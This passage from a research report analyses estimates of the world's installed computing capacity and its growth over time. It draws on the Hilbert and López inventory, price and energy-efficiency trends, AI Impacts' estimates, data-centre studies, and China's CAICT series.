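The last figure is less certain than the general slowdown. It averages an annual fall of 11% for whole-number throughput with a rise of 15% for single floating-point tasks. It also depends on where the periods begin and end. When Coyle and Hampton divided the data at 2006, 2013 and 2017, they found that the price barely changed between 2013 and 2017, then fell by about 14% a year until 2022. Prices for these years also reflect strong demand and the chip shortage that began in 2020.

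The cost per operation of GPUs was still falling by about 17% a year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people did on each kind of chip, so they tried different assumptions about GPUs' share. The combined price fell by 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of use by 2022, and by 17% a year if they made up half. Researchers can't say how fast the average price of computation fell without knowing which chips people bought and used.

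### Speed and electricity

Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance data from Nordhaus and added 40 machines. They found that the speed of personal computers doubled every 1.5 years from 1975, when the Altair 8800 kit came out, to 2009.

They also measured how many calculations each computer could do per kilowatt-hour, dividing the calculations it could perform in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. This efficiency doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. It doubled even faster in the vacuum-tube era, every 1.35 years from 1946 to 1958, so the trend can't have depended on microchips alone.

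For personal computers, energy efficiency doubled every 1.52 years, almost exactly the same rate as speed, so a typical machine became much faster without using much more power. Smaller transistors brought both gains, as Dennard scaling would predict.

The 2011 paper gave a single rate for the whole period, which hid a slowdown near its end. Koomey later analysed the years after 2000 separately and found a doubling time of 2.6 years. According to *Calculating the Potential of Computing Efficiency*, multiple cores had not made up for the loss of Dennard scaling, and a doubling every two and a half years gives about a 16-fold gain per decade, compared with 100-fold at the old rate.

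The slowdown began while computers were still far from the theoretical limit on efficiency. In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers based on moving electrons could in theory become 100 billion times as efficient as they were then. Koomey and colleagues put the improvement by 2009 at about 40,000-fold, which would leave room for a further 2.5-million-fold improvement.

The world's installed computing capacity can't grow faster than energy efficiency for long unless the machines draw more electricity. If capacity doubled every 18 months and efficiency every 2.6 years, capacity would grow about 100-fold in ten years and efficiency about 14-fold. Running all the machines at full load would then take about seven times as much power.

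### World capacity before 1986

No continuous series of the world's computing capacity exists for 1959 to 1985, and the surviving counts of computers are patchy. *Data processing technology and economics* (Phister, 1976) contains figures on the production, distribution and use of data-processing equipment, but estimating capacity from a count of machines also requires data on their performance.

Trade magazines counted the early machines model by model. Computers and Automation's *Digital Computer Census* (1962) lists 7,312 general-purpose computers from US manufacturers at the end of 1961, slightly more than half of which used transistors. A year later the magazine's total was 12,882, but this included some simple calculators that the first list had put in a separate class. Without them, the total was about 11,600, an increase of 58% in one year. An undated report by the US Bureau of Labor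 Statistics describes rapid growth through the 1950s and 1960s and puts the number of electronic computers at more than 100,000.

We can roughly estimate capacity in December 1962 by multiplying the 11,600 machines by the median speed of 1960s computers in Nordhaus's data. That median is 2.9 million of his units, or about 0.02 MIPS, since he equates 150 million units with one MIPS. The total is roughly 225 MIPS.

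Koomey and colleagues estimate that people had 23.1 million personal computers in 1985, based on past sales and assuming that each machine lasted five years. At Nordhaus's median speed for the 1980s, one MIPS, these machines would have had a combined speed of about 23 million MIPS.

By this estimate, capacity rose about 100,000-fold in 23 years, doubling every 17 months. The number of machines rose about 2,000-fold and the speed of each rose about 50-fold, so most of the growth came from people and companies buying more computers.

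Both totals could easily be several times too high or too low. The 1962 count leaves out computers made outside the United States. It also assumes that every machine had average speed, although a few large ones provided much of the computing power. The magazine lists 213 IBM 7090s. Each could perform about 100,000 FLOP/s, according to *The First Compute Arms Race* (2025), a history of computers in weather forecasting, so together they could perform about 21 million FLOP/s. The 1985 figure leaves out all the larger computers, but probably assumes too high a speed for home machines. If the 100,000-fold increase is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the doubling time lies between 14 and 21 months.

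Nordhaus made a similar estimate for the United States. He put computing power per hour worked at about 0.001 of a manual worker's in 1900, about one by the middle of the century and about 10<sup>12</sup> by 2005. This also gives a doubling time of about 17 months from 1950 to 2005. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates rely on his figures for machine speed. The 17-month doubling time is somewhat shorter than the 21 months for training compute between 1952 and 2010, though the errors are large enough that the two quantities could have grown at the same pace.

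Records from single institutions are more exact but vary widely. *The First Compute Arms Race* reports that the speed of the US weather service's computers rose from 12,000 FLOP/s in 1958 to 10 million FLOP/s in 1973, doubling every 19 months. The speed of the Japanese weather service's computers doubled every 25 months between 1959 and 1982. In Britain, the doubling time was less than 11 months between 1959 and 1971, largely because the first machine ran at only 300 FLOP/s. Weather services replace their computers only every few years, so the measured growth rate depends heavily on the first and last machines in the record.

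### Why Moore's law can't give the growth of the world total

World capacity depends on four factors that can each change at their own pace:

capacity = number of chips × area per chip × transistors per unit area × operations per second per transistor

Moore's law covers only the number of transistors on a chip, so it leaves out other sources of growth in computing power. According to Koomey and colleagues, the number of personal computers rose 11-fold between 1980 and 1985, from 2.1 million to 23.1 million. If the average machine in use sped up at the same rate as new models, it became about ten times faster, and the combined capacity of all personal computers grew about 110-fold, doubling every nine months. Moore's law alone would have given less than a sixfold increase. Total capacity, including mainframes, must have grown more slowly, because personal computers started from almost nothing.

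The number of chips depends on how much people spend, and cheaper computing encouraged them to spend more. Nordhaus found that computers, software and office equipment grew from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000. Computing capacity could therefore grow faster than performance per dollar for decades.

Each transistor also did more work as clock speeds rose, until the mid-2000s. More recently, chip designers have gained speed by specialising. Epoch AI notes that AI developers have moved to number formats with fewer bits, on chips built for those formats. Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs simpler circuits, so the same number of transistors can perform more operations. These gains increase computing capacity for AI but don't help programs that need 64-bit numbers.

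A count of all transistors ever made would account for the number, area and density of chips, but it would be a weak check on computing capacity. Many transistors store data instead of calculating, and the chip at the end of Moore's 1975 trend line was a memory device. The count would also include transistors in discarded machines, although this matters less when production is growing fast.

Transistor counts may be more useful for tracking changes in production. Coyle and Hampton describe a 2023 study in which David Byrne and colleagues measured the semiconductor industry's output by the number of transistors on different types of chip. Compared with official statistics, their index shows a smaller boom in the 1990s and a milder slowdown from the late 2000s. Growth in single-task speed was slowing sharply in those years, so chip production, processor speed and world capacity can't be used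 as measures of one another.

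## The inventory of the world's computers, 1986–2007

Moore's law and benchmark tests describe chips and single machines, so measuring the world total also requires a count of machines. The best-known count is in Hilbert and López's *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They multiplied the number of devices of each kind by their typical speed. They estimated that the installed capacity of general-purpose computers grew 58% a year between 1986 and 2007, reaching 6.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> instructions a second. Storage capacity grew only 23% a year.

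Their 2012 articles on method contain slightly revised data and a wider total that includes chips built into cars, appliances and other devices. This total rose from 730 trillion instructions a second in 1986 to 196 quintillion in 2007, doubling every 14 months on average. Its growth rate rose from each seven-year period to the next.

### What Hilbert and López counted

Hilbert and López call a computer general-purpose if its user can decide what it computes. This group includes PCs (desktops and laptops), servers and mainframes, supercomputers, games consoles, mobile phones and handheld organisers, and pocket calculators. They consider this part of the inventory complete. They based their computing estimates on about 300 sources, including the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers and published collections of PC speed tests.

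Hilbert and López included three kinds of application-specific computers, which do a fixed job inside another device. Digital signal processors convert between digital data and continuous signals such as sound, for example in CD players and modems. Microcontrollers run machines from microwave ovens to cars. GPUs compute the images that a screen displays.

Hilbert and López's count of application-specific computers leaves out many simple logic chips. They mainly wanted to show that application-specific computers had more capacity than general-purpose ones and that the gap was growing, and the three kinds they counted were enough for that. The omission makes the published totals too low. If the omitted chips held a larger share of capacity in 1986 than in 2007, the true total also grew more slowly than the published one.

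The totals are for 1986, 1993, 2000 and 2007. Hilbert and López chose these years because the storage and communication parts of the study measured compressed data, and statistics on compression were too scarce for a yearly series. They wanted the years far enough apart for people to have adopted new compression software, and at least three periods of equal length, because one or two can give a false idea of whether growth is linear, exponential or levelling off. The last year with reliable worldwide statistics was 2007.

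The dot-com boom can't explain why growth was faster in 2000–2007 than in 1993–2000. One of the inventory's four years, 2000, falls at the height of the boom. If companies bought unusually many computers just before then, this would raise measured growth in the earlier period and lower it in the later one.

### Growth in each period

The growth rates and doubling times below follow from the four totals:

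| Period | Capacity at the end (instructions per second) | Increase | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–1993 | 22.5 quadrillion | 31-fold | 63% | 17.0 months |
| 1993–2000 | 1.8 quintillion | 80-fold | 87% | 13.3 months |
| 2000–2007 | 196 quintillion | 109-fold | 95% | 12.4 months |
| 1986–2007 | 196 quintillion | about 270,000-fold | 81% | 14.0 months |

The change between the last two periods is small, but too large for rounding to explain. The total for 2000 could be anywhere from 1.75 to 1.85 quintillion, which would change either doubling time by only about 0.1 months.

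A small part of the speed-up comes from the changing mix of machines. In the revised data, general-purpose capacity grew 61% a year and application-specific capacity 86%. As application-specific capacity becomes a larger part of the total, the total grows faster even if neither rate changes. But with both rates constant, the doubling time would have shortened only from 14.4 months in the first period to 13.6 in the last, so most of the speed-up must have come from changes in the rates themselves.

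General-purpose computers' share of the world's computing power fell from 41% in 1986 to 3% in 2007, mainly because of GPUs. Microcontrollers provided most of the world's computing power until the mid-1990s, when GPUs overtook them.

In notes on the distribution of the world's computing, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, Naik (2014) cites the 2011 paper as showing that growth in general-purpose capacity peaked at more than 80% a year around 1998 and was back near its long-run average by 2007. Growth in total capacity kept accelerating after 2000, so the extra growth must have come from application-specific chips such as GPUs. In 2007 most GPUs were drawing images for games and other software, so this growth had little to do with AI.

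For general-purpose computers, the revised growth rate of 61% a year fits the published totals better than the original 58%. General-purpose capacity in 1986 was 41% of 730 trillion instructions a second, or about 300 trillion, and growing from there to 6.4 quintillion in 2007 requires 61% a year. At 58%, capacity would have had to start at about 430 trillion to reach the same total. Over 21 years, the higher rate gives about one and a half times as much growth. Capacity doubles every 17.5 months at 61% a year and every 18 months at 58%.

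### From calculators to PCs and consoles

The makeup of general-purpose capacity also changed greatly. The blog post *No kidding* (2011) quotes a news report on the study with the shares for 1986, and Hilbert and López give those for 2007:

| Device | Installed capacity, 1986 | Installed capacity, 2007 | Capacity weighted by hours of use, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | 33% | 66% | 52% |
| Games consoles | 9% | 25% | 20% |
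| Mobile phones and organisers | very small | 6% | 13% |
| Servers and mainframes | 17% | 3% | 11% |
| Supercomputers | very small | 0.3% | 4% |
| Pocket calculators | 40% | 0.03% | 0% |

Pocket calculators provided about a sixth of the computing power counted for 1986, a total that includes application-specific chips. Little of the calculators' power was useful for anything but arithmetic. Naik notes that a calculator performing ten floating-point operations a second is fast enough for most people. By 2000 calculators had almost vanished from the total, and the share held by PCs had peaked at 86%. Excluding calculators would raise the growth of general-purpose capacity from 61% to about 65% a year.

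Naik gives supercomputers 0.03% of installed capacity in 2007 and calculators 0.3%, but the usage figures fit better if these two shares are swapped. Supercomputers run almost around the clock, while general-purpose computers as a whole used only 6–9% of their installed capacity. If supercomputers made up 0.3% of installed capacity, their share weighted by hours of use would be about 4%, as Hilbert and López report.

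### Counting devices or counting money

Researchers can also estimate capacity from spending instead of counting devices. Hilbert and López see no theoretical reason to prefer either method and say the choice usually depends on which records exist.

Estimating the work of company servers from spending requires assuming that companies bought the most efficient machines for their needs. If they paid more than necessary, the estimated capacity is too high. A device count doesn't need this assumption, but it can be inaccurate if people keep old machines for longer than the researcher thinks, or if the models tested for speed are faster than those most people own.

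Prices can also serve as a check on a device count. Grace (2016), of the research group AI Impacts, multiplied Hilbert and López's total for 2007 by a price of about half a cent per MIPS:

200 trillion MIPS × $0.005 per MIPS = $1 trillion

This was about 1.5% of the world's economic output that year, a plausible share for all the computing hardware in existence.

The total fits less well with sales figures. A stock that grows 95% a year gets about half its capacity from the latest year's purchases, so the machines and chips added in 2007 would have cost almost $500 billion at Grace's price. One of the market estimates she cites puts the computer hardware industry's revenue at $193 billion in 2009, and another at about $320 billion. GPUs probably explain much of the gap, because they perform more operations per dollar than other processors. But the total for 2007 could also be two or three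 times too high, and this check is too rough to reveal that.

### One unit for very different machines

Hilbert and López measured speed in MIPS on version 1.1 of Dhrystone, a small test program that contains no floating-point arithmetic. This rating compares running times instead of counting instructions. If a program takes 100 seconds on a reference computer rated at 1 MIPS and two seconds on a newer machine, the newer machine is rated at 50 MIPS. The usual reference was the VAX-11/780, a minicomputer from the 1970s.

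The result holds only for that program and input, according to *IMD4 MIPS MOPS and Other FLOPS*, a supplement to a computer architecture textbook. Another program might run 30 or 80 times as fast on the newer machine. Better compilers, which translate programs into instructions, could also make programs run faster on the reference computer, so engineers had to decide whether to stop updating its software.

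Hilbert and López acknowledge that MIPS ratings can favour some computer designs over others, but they chose MIPS because most published ratings from the 1980s and 1990s use it. They rejected the SPEC tests because SPEC replaces its programs too often for consistent comparisons over time.

Dhrystone probably makes growth look somewhat too fast. The program is so small that a modern processor can keep all of it in its own fast memory, whereas larger programs often have to wait for data from main memory. Processors sped up much more than main memory did over these years, so this waiting increasingly limited the speed of larger programs.

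GPUs are harder to add to the total because their makers rate them in FLOP/s, which Hilbert and López had to convert into MIPS. No single conversion is right for every machine. An old calculator chip needs many instructions for one floating-point operation, while one GPU instruction can perform many such operations at once. A GPU's rating is also usually its theoretical peak, whereas a Dhrystone rating is measured by running a program.

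An error in the conversion would affect the 2007 total more than the long-run growth rate. If the error made application-specific capacity in 2007 ten times too high but left the 1986 total unchanged, the corrected total for 2007 would be about 25 quintillion instructions a second instead of 196 quintillion. Growth since 1986 would fall from 81% to about 65% a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 14 months to about 17.

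The speed-up after 2000 is less certain because it came almost entirely from GPUs. If the conversion factor overstated GPU capacity by the same proportion in 2000 and 2007, GPU capacity still grew at the measured rate, but it made up a smaller share of the total. The overall speed-up would then be smaller, or might disappear.

The inventory leaves out software progress. Hilbert and López note that a 1 MIPS computer could do things in 2007 that a 1 MIPS computer could not have done in 1986, because programmers had found better algorithms. By their reckoning, an algorithm that runs twice as fast is equivalent to about a year and a half of hardware progress. To include such gains, they would have needed to know which algorithms each kind of device runs and how often, and nobody collects these statistics.

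Their storage and communication figures, unlike their computing figures, include software progress in the form of better compression. They estimate that an internet connection of a given speed carried three times as much information in 2007 as in 1986. Their growth rates for computing and communication are therefore not quite comparable. Leaving out software is the right choice for measuring installed hardware capacity, and the omission matters only if someone takes growth in capacity as growth in what computers could accomplish.

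### Signs that PCs and servers were too slow in the 2007 count

A later estimate points to an error in Hilbert and López's figures for general-purpose computing. *Long-run electricity consumption in computing* (Pinto, Brockway and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much computing the world's machines did each year from 1975 to 2022 by multiplying the number of machines by their speed and hours of use. Its result for 1986 has the same order of magnitude as Hilbert and López's, but its results for 1993, 2000 and 2007 are about ten times as high as theirs.

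Pinto and colleagues attribute most of the difference in 1993 and 2000 to longer hours of use, which have no effect on installed capacity. In 2007, however, the PCs and servers in their data are also about five times as fast as those in Hilbert and López's. They give two reasons for this. Hilbert and López used a single factor to convert speeds into MIPS, while Pinto and colleagues used several, taken from computers rated both in MIPS and on another test. Hilbert and López also had speed data only up to 2006 and extended the series to 2007 in a straight line.

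The conversion is probably the more important reason. PC speeds were growing by about 59% a year, so even a poor guess for a single year could explain only a small part of a fivefold difference.

Hilbert and López's figures also suggest that they underestimated the speed of PCs in 2007. They put the combined capacity of all PCs at about 100 trillion instructions a second in 1986 and 4.2 quintillion in 2007, an increase of about 42,000-fold. If the speed of a PC doubled every 18 months, as Koomey and colleagues found, it rose about 16,000-fold over those 21 years, so the number of PCs would have risen only 2.6-fold. Starting from the 23 million PCs that Koomey and colleagues estimated for 1985, this would give about 60 million in 2007, when people had many hundreds of millions.

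The 1986 figure may be wrong too. It is 100 trillion instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS, about four times the rough estimate of 23 million MIPS for 1985 based on Nordhaus's median speed. One year of growth can't explain all of this difference. If the 1986 figure is too high, general-purpose capacity grew even faster than correcting the 2007 figure alone would suggest.

Counting PCs and servers as five times as fast in 2007 would multiply the estimate of general-purpose capacity that year by almost four. Annual growth since 1986 would rise from 61% to about 71%, and the doubling time would fall from 17.5 months to about 15. The correction would also raise the growth factor for each year between 2000 and 2007 by about a fifth, so general-purpose computers may have contributed more to the speed-up than the original data show. The wider total would rise by less than a tenth, because GPUs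 account for most of it.

### How much of the capacity people used

The figure of 6.4 quintillion instructions a second is installed capacity, but some accounts treat it as computing actually done. USC, Hilbert's university, said in its press release *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011) that the world's computers "computed" this many instructions, and Naik describes the figure the same way. At 6–9% use, the computers carried out only 0.4 to 0.6 quintillion instructions a second.

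Hours of use vary greatly between devices. If the average rate of use in 2007 was 7.5%, the shares in the table imply that people used a typical PC or games console for about an hour and a half a day, and a phone for about four hours. Hilbert and López assumed that servers were in use a third of the time.

Pinto and colleagues think these hours are too short. Hilbert and López treated every PC as a home computer, but Pinto and colleagues assumed that office PCs run eight hours a day, five days a week, and that servers run 24 hours a day. These changes roughly doubled the hours of PCs and servers in 2007, which would raise the overall rate of use to about 12%.

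Even the lower rate of 6–9% overstates use. Hilbert and López had no worldwide data on how busy processors are, so they counted every hour of use as an hour at full speed. They note that this inflates the figures for devices such as phones, which are idle for much of the time people use them, relative to those for supercomputers, which are heavily loaded whenever they run. Their assumption that servers are in use around the clock has the same flaw, since a server may be idle for much of the night.

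Hilbert and López measured the difference for internet connections by comparing the time people reported spending online in 2007 with the traffic on the internet's main lines. The average user was online for 96 minutes a day, but the traffic was equivalent to only nine minutes at the connection's full speed. If processors were busy for a similar fraction of the time, the rate of use for general-purpose computers would fall from 6–9% to less than 1%. Naik cites an estimate by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that people use between 0.1% and 1% of their home computers' capacity.

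## Estimates of total world capacity since 2007

Hilbert and López's inventory ends in 2007, and no one seems to have repeated the full count for a later year. Pinto and colleagues' figures run to 2022, but they measure computing done rather than installed capacity. To estimate capacity since 2007, researchers have had to extend the old trend, infer it from hardware spending, or count only part of the world's machines.

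None of their estimates shows the world total growing faster after 2010 than it did before 2007. Growth did speed up sharply after 2023 in a Chinese series for servers and supercomputers, but that series leaves out phones, PCs and games consoles.

### Extrapolation and its price

Naik extended the inventory to 2014. He guessed that the world's computers could together perform 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP/s at full speed, and that people used about a hundredth of this capacity. He added that running them all this way would take a prohibitive amount of energy.

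Extending the inventory's growth rates to 2014 gives a figure only at the bottom of this range. Application-specific chips could perform about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> instructions a second in 2007. If their capacity grew by 83% a year, the rate Naik quotes, it would have increased about 69-fold by 2014, to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup>. General-purpose computers would have added only about 1% to that figure.

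Naik may have arrived at the top of the range by reading the 2007 figures as computing actually done. If machines had been performing 10<sup>22</sup> operations a second in 2014, and this was only 1% of their capacity, they could have performed 10<sup>24</sup>.

AI Impacts (2016), in *Global computing capacity*, objected that the world could not have afforded so much hardware. GPUs were the cheapest source of computing power it knew of, at about $3 per billion FLOP/s, or $1 per year if hardware lasts three years. At that price, maintaining a stock of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s would cost $10 trillion a year, and 10<sup>24</sup> would cost $1,000 trillion. World output was about $80 trillion, so hardware would have taken between 13% and 1,300% of it. A growing stock would cost even more, because buyers have to add machines as well as replace old ones.

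AI Impacts then made its own estimate from spending. It put the world's spending on hardware in 2015 at $300 billion to $1,500 billion and divided this by the price:

$300 billion ÷ $3 per billion FLOP/s = 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s

$1,500 billion ÷ $3 per billion FLOP/s = 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s

Multiplying by three, to include hardware bought in the two previous years, gives 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

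The spending range is wide because the market figures differed widely. The data company Statista put spending on computing hardware at $418 billion in 2012, but a separate Statista series put it at $987 billion in 2013 and $1,075 billion in 2015. AI Impacts found no explanation for the gap.

Multiplying by three also assumes that people bought the same amount of capacity each year. If purchases had grown 60% a year, three years of purchases would total only about twice the latest year's, so faster growth lowers the estimated stock. The estimate would also be lower if many buyers paid more than the lowest price, and higher if machines lasted longer than three years or prices had fallen since early 2015.

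AI Impacts judged that these corrections would lower the estimate by less than a factor of four, which took the bottom of the range down to 7.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s. But Hilbert and López had already estimated about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> for 2007, and AI Impacts thought it unlikely that the world's capacity had shrunk since then. It therefore raised the bottom of the range to the 2007 figure and settled on 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> to 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the end of 2015.

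### The apparent slowdown after 2007

This range is 1 to 7.5 times the 2007 inventory. AI Impacts spread the increase over nine years and got growth of 0% to 25% a year. Over the eight years from the end of 2007 to the end of 2015, the upper figure would be 29%. Hilbert and López had found annual growth of 61% for general-purpose computers and 86% for application-specific ones.

AI Impacts called such a large change in the long-run rate surprising and wasn't sure what had caused it, if it was real. The price of computation may have stopped falling so fast, or people may have cut their spending because extra hardware no longer brought large returns.

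AI Impacts set the bottom of its range equal to the 2007 total, so the 0% is not really a finding. The 25% depends heavily on the price. AI Impacts had checked the 2007 total using a price equivalent to $5 per billion instructions a second. If an instruction is roughly equivalent to a floating-point operation, as AI Impacts assumed, the price fell only from $5 to $3 in eight years, or about 6% a year.

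In Coyle and Hampton's data, processor prices fell about 19% a year between 2005 and 2015. At that rate, $5 in 2007 would have become about 93 cents in 2015, and the same spending would have bought more than three times as much capacity. Without AI Impacts' other corrections, growth since 2007 would have been between about 22% and 49% a year. That is still well below the earlier rates, so growth likely slowed, though probably by less than AI Impacts estimated.

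AI Impacts now marks the 2016 estimate as out of date and warns that it may have been wrong even for 2015, because it doesn't yet account for new information. AI Impacts doesn't say what this information is, but directs readers to a later estimate that covers only GPUs and Google's TPUs.

That estimate, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), gives 3.98 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 × 10<sup>21</sup> to 7.77 × 10<sup>21</sup>. It also starts from spending, but treats each year separately:

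capacity = the sum, over all years, of (spending on GPUs × FLOP/s per dollar × share of GPUs still working)

AI Impacts took the size of the GPU market from consulting firms' reports and the performance per dollar from a trend line fitted to a dataset of GPUs. It assumed that a GPU lasts six years on average. For the low estimate it assumed three years, based on a study of GPUs in data centres, and for the high estimate it assumed that every GPU sold since 2010 still existed.

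AI Impacts had less data on TPUs. Google had reported 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s for its data centre in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts assumed that the six other sites with TPUs each had the same number of chips. This gave 2.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, less than 1% of the total. The TPU figures are for 16-bit numbers and the GPU figures are for 32-bit numbers, but this mismatch hardly affects the total because the TPU share is so small.

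The main weakness is the market data. The consulting firms' full reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts could not be sure what they covered. A sample from one report suggested that the reports include GPUs built into phones and laptops. If they cover only GPUs sold separately, the estimated total is much too low.

As a check, AI Impacts calculated that training PaLM, a large Google language model, had used about 0.01% of the estimated capacity for 64 days. It found this plausible, but 0.1% or 0.001% would have seemed plausible too.

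Comparing the central figure with AI Impacts' range for the end of 2015 implies growth of between 14% and 51% a year. But AI Impacts meant the 2015 range to cover all hardware and used different price data for it.

### Workloads and servers in data centres

Researchers who study the electricity use of data centres have better records, though only for part of the world's computers. In *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020) modelled the world's data centres using data on equipment, efficiency and market structure. They measured computing output in "compute instances", or virtual machines. A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, so one server can run many.

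Koomey (2020), who co-wrote the study, reports in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* that the number of instances grew 6.5-fold from 2010 to 2018. That is 26% a year, or a doubling about every three years. The number of physical servers rose only 30%, so the average server was running five times as many instances as in 2010.

The number of instances is a poor measure of capacity because it reflects how many applications the servers host, as AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020) explains, and not how many operations they can perform. Dividing a half-idle server into five virtual machines raises the count without adding capacity. Replacing a server with a model twice as fast adds capacity but may leave the count unchanged.

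We can estimate the growth in server capacity in two other ways. One is to multiply the number of servers by their speed. By Coyle and Hampton's figures, throughput doubled about every two years until 2015 and every four years afterward, so it rose roughly ninefold between 2010 and 2018. With 30% more servers, total capacity would have grown about 12-fold, or 36% a year, if the average server in use improved as quickly as new models did.

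The other way to estimate capacity is to multiply the electricity used by computing equipment by the amount of computing it does per kilowatt-hour. Data centres used 194 terawatt-hours in 2010 and 205 in 2018. The total electricity they used for each kilowatt-hour that went to computing equipment fell by a quarter, mainly because cooling used less, so the equipment received about 40% more electricity. If the computing it could do per kilowatt-hour doubled every 2.6 years, as Koomey found for computers after 2000, its capacity also grew about 12-fold.

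Both calculations are approximate, and some of the electricity went to storage and networks. But both suggest that data-centre capacity grew faster than the count of instances and more slowly than total world capacity did before 2007. People were moving work from their own machines to data centres in these years, so computing capacity elsewhere may have grown even more slowly.

The Chip Letter's *Deep Thought, Deep Learning and the World's Total Computing Resources*, an article in a newsletter on the history of chips, estimates the total for 2023. It covers supercomputers and public clouds, the data centres that rent out computing to customers, and leaves out consumer devices and companies' private data centres. All the figures are for 64-bit arithmetic:

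| Machines | Capacity, 64-bit exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| The 500 fastest listed supercomputers, June 2023 | 5.2 |
| Ordinary servers in public clouds | 15 |
| GPUs already in public clouds | less than 10 |
| Nvidia H100s expected to ship in 2023 | about 14 |

The figure for ordinary servers is 30 million machines times 500 billion FLOP/s each, which The Chip Letter calls "a wild guess". The H100 figure has a firmer basis because it uses Nvidia's reported shipment forecast of 550,000 chips and the 26 trillion FLOP/s specified for the slower H100 model. One year's H100s would therefore have added more than half as much capacity as all public clouds already had.

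The comparison depends heavily on the choice of number format. Each H100 can perform 756 trillion operations a second on its tensor cores, circuits designed for the multiplications in neural networks. On that measure, The Chip Letter puts the new chips at about 400 exaFLOP/s and everything older at less than 50, an eightfold difference. This exaggerates the jump because it counts tensor cores only for the new chips, although Nvidia's previous generation also had them.

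The Chip Letter gives no earlier total, so its estimate can't be used to calculate a long-run growth rate. It is mainly useful for showing how much a total can depend on the definition of capacity. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that China's industry ministry had reported 197 exaFLOP/s for China alone, several times The Chip Letter's world total before the new chips.

### China's yearly world totals

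The nearest thing to a continuing world series comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the same ministry. It has published estimates of Chinese and world computing power almost every year since 2021. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), a blue book on advanced computing, sets out the method. For servers, CAICT uses this sum:

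capacity = the sum, over the last six years, of (servers shipped that year × their average performance)

It calculates a separate total for AI servers, which contain GPUs or other AI chips, and estimates supercomputer capacity from the TOP500 ranking and manufacturers' data. All results are in 32-bit FLOP/s, converted where necessary. The series leaves out PCs, phones, games consoles and chips built into other devices.

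Leaving out servers more than six years old makes little difference, because with capacity growing 39% a year, they would make up at most 14% of the total.

CAICT's blue book gives the world total for 2023. Dividing China's total by its share of the world gives the totals for 2021 and 2022, using figures from CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2022年）* (2022) and *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023). The newest world total, for June 2025, comes from *2026年全球算力规模保持高速稳定增长*, an article by the Chinese market research firm Qianzhan, which cites CAICT. The Chinese figures in the last row come from an industry report described in Song's *报告：中国算力总规模世界第二，五大细分赛道增势明确* (2026), which dates them only to 2025.

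| Date | China, exaFLOP/s | China's share | World, exaFLOP/s | World growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 202 | 33% | about 610 | – |
| 2022 | 302 | 33% | about 910 | about 48% |
| 2023 | 435 | 31% | 1,397 | 54% |
| June 2025 | 962 | 21% | 4,495 | about 118% |

The last growth rate is correct only if the 2023 total is a year-end figure. It corresponds to a doubling time of less than 11 months, compared with 25 months at CAICT's average rate of 39% a year for 2016–2023. CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书* (2021) puts China's growth in 2020 at 55%, about 16 percentage points above the world's, which implies that world growth that year was also about 39%.

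AI servers account for almost all of the speed-up. Their capacity rose from 875 to 3,846 exaFLOP/s between 2023 and June 2025, or about 2.7× a year. This is somewhat less than the 3.3× a year that Epoch AI gives for AI chips since 2022. Over the same period, the capacity of ordinary servers rose from 497 to 597 exaFLOP/s, or about 13% a year. Supercomputer capacity doubled but remained small, rising from 25 to 52 exaFLOP/s.

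The increase was larger than CAICT had expected. In January 2025 it forecast that the world total would pass 16,000 exaFLOP/s by 2030, which would require growth of about 42% a year from 2023. By June 2025 the total was nearly twice what that growth rate would have produced.

But part of the jump might come from a change in number format. Qianzhan doesn't give the format of the 2025 total. If CAICT had switched to 16-bit ratings for AI servers, and these are twice the 32-bit ones, the comparable total would be about 2,570 exaFLOP/s. Growth since 2023 would then have been about 50% a year, with no speed-up.

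This mix-up is easy to make with Chinese statistics. *报告指出：我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (Gao, 2026) reports the National Data Administration's figure of 1,590 exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic for China's AI computing alone at the end of 2025. This is far more than the table's 962 exaFLOP/s for all Chinese computing, though the later date probably explains some of the difference.

Sales provide a check that doesn't depend on number formats. The world's server sales rose from $136 billion in 2023 (from figures in CAICT's blue book) to $314 billion in 2025 (from Qianzhan's), or about 52% a year. Between 2021 and 2023 they grew only about 17% a year. If each dollar also bought about 30% more computing every year, as Epoch AI has found for AI chips, the amount of capacity added roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025.

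The world total rose by about 490 exaFLOP/s in 2023. If additions doubled every year after that, the total would have reached about 3,200 exaFLOP/s by June 2025, growing about 73% a year. Growth therefore probably did speed up, even if the 118% figure is too high.

Another weakness of CAICT's totals is that, for China, the total from servers shipped grows much faster than the capacity CAICT reports for data centres and other computing facilities. These facilities had 140 exaFLOP/s in 2021 and 230 in 2023, growing 28% a year, while the total from shipments grew 47% a year and was almost twice as high by 2023. Some of the shipped servers may sit in company offices or may not have been installed yet, but that can't easily explain the difference in growth rates. CAICT publishes no facilities count for the world, so we can't tell whether the same gap exists elsewhere.

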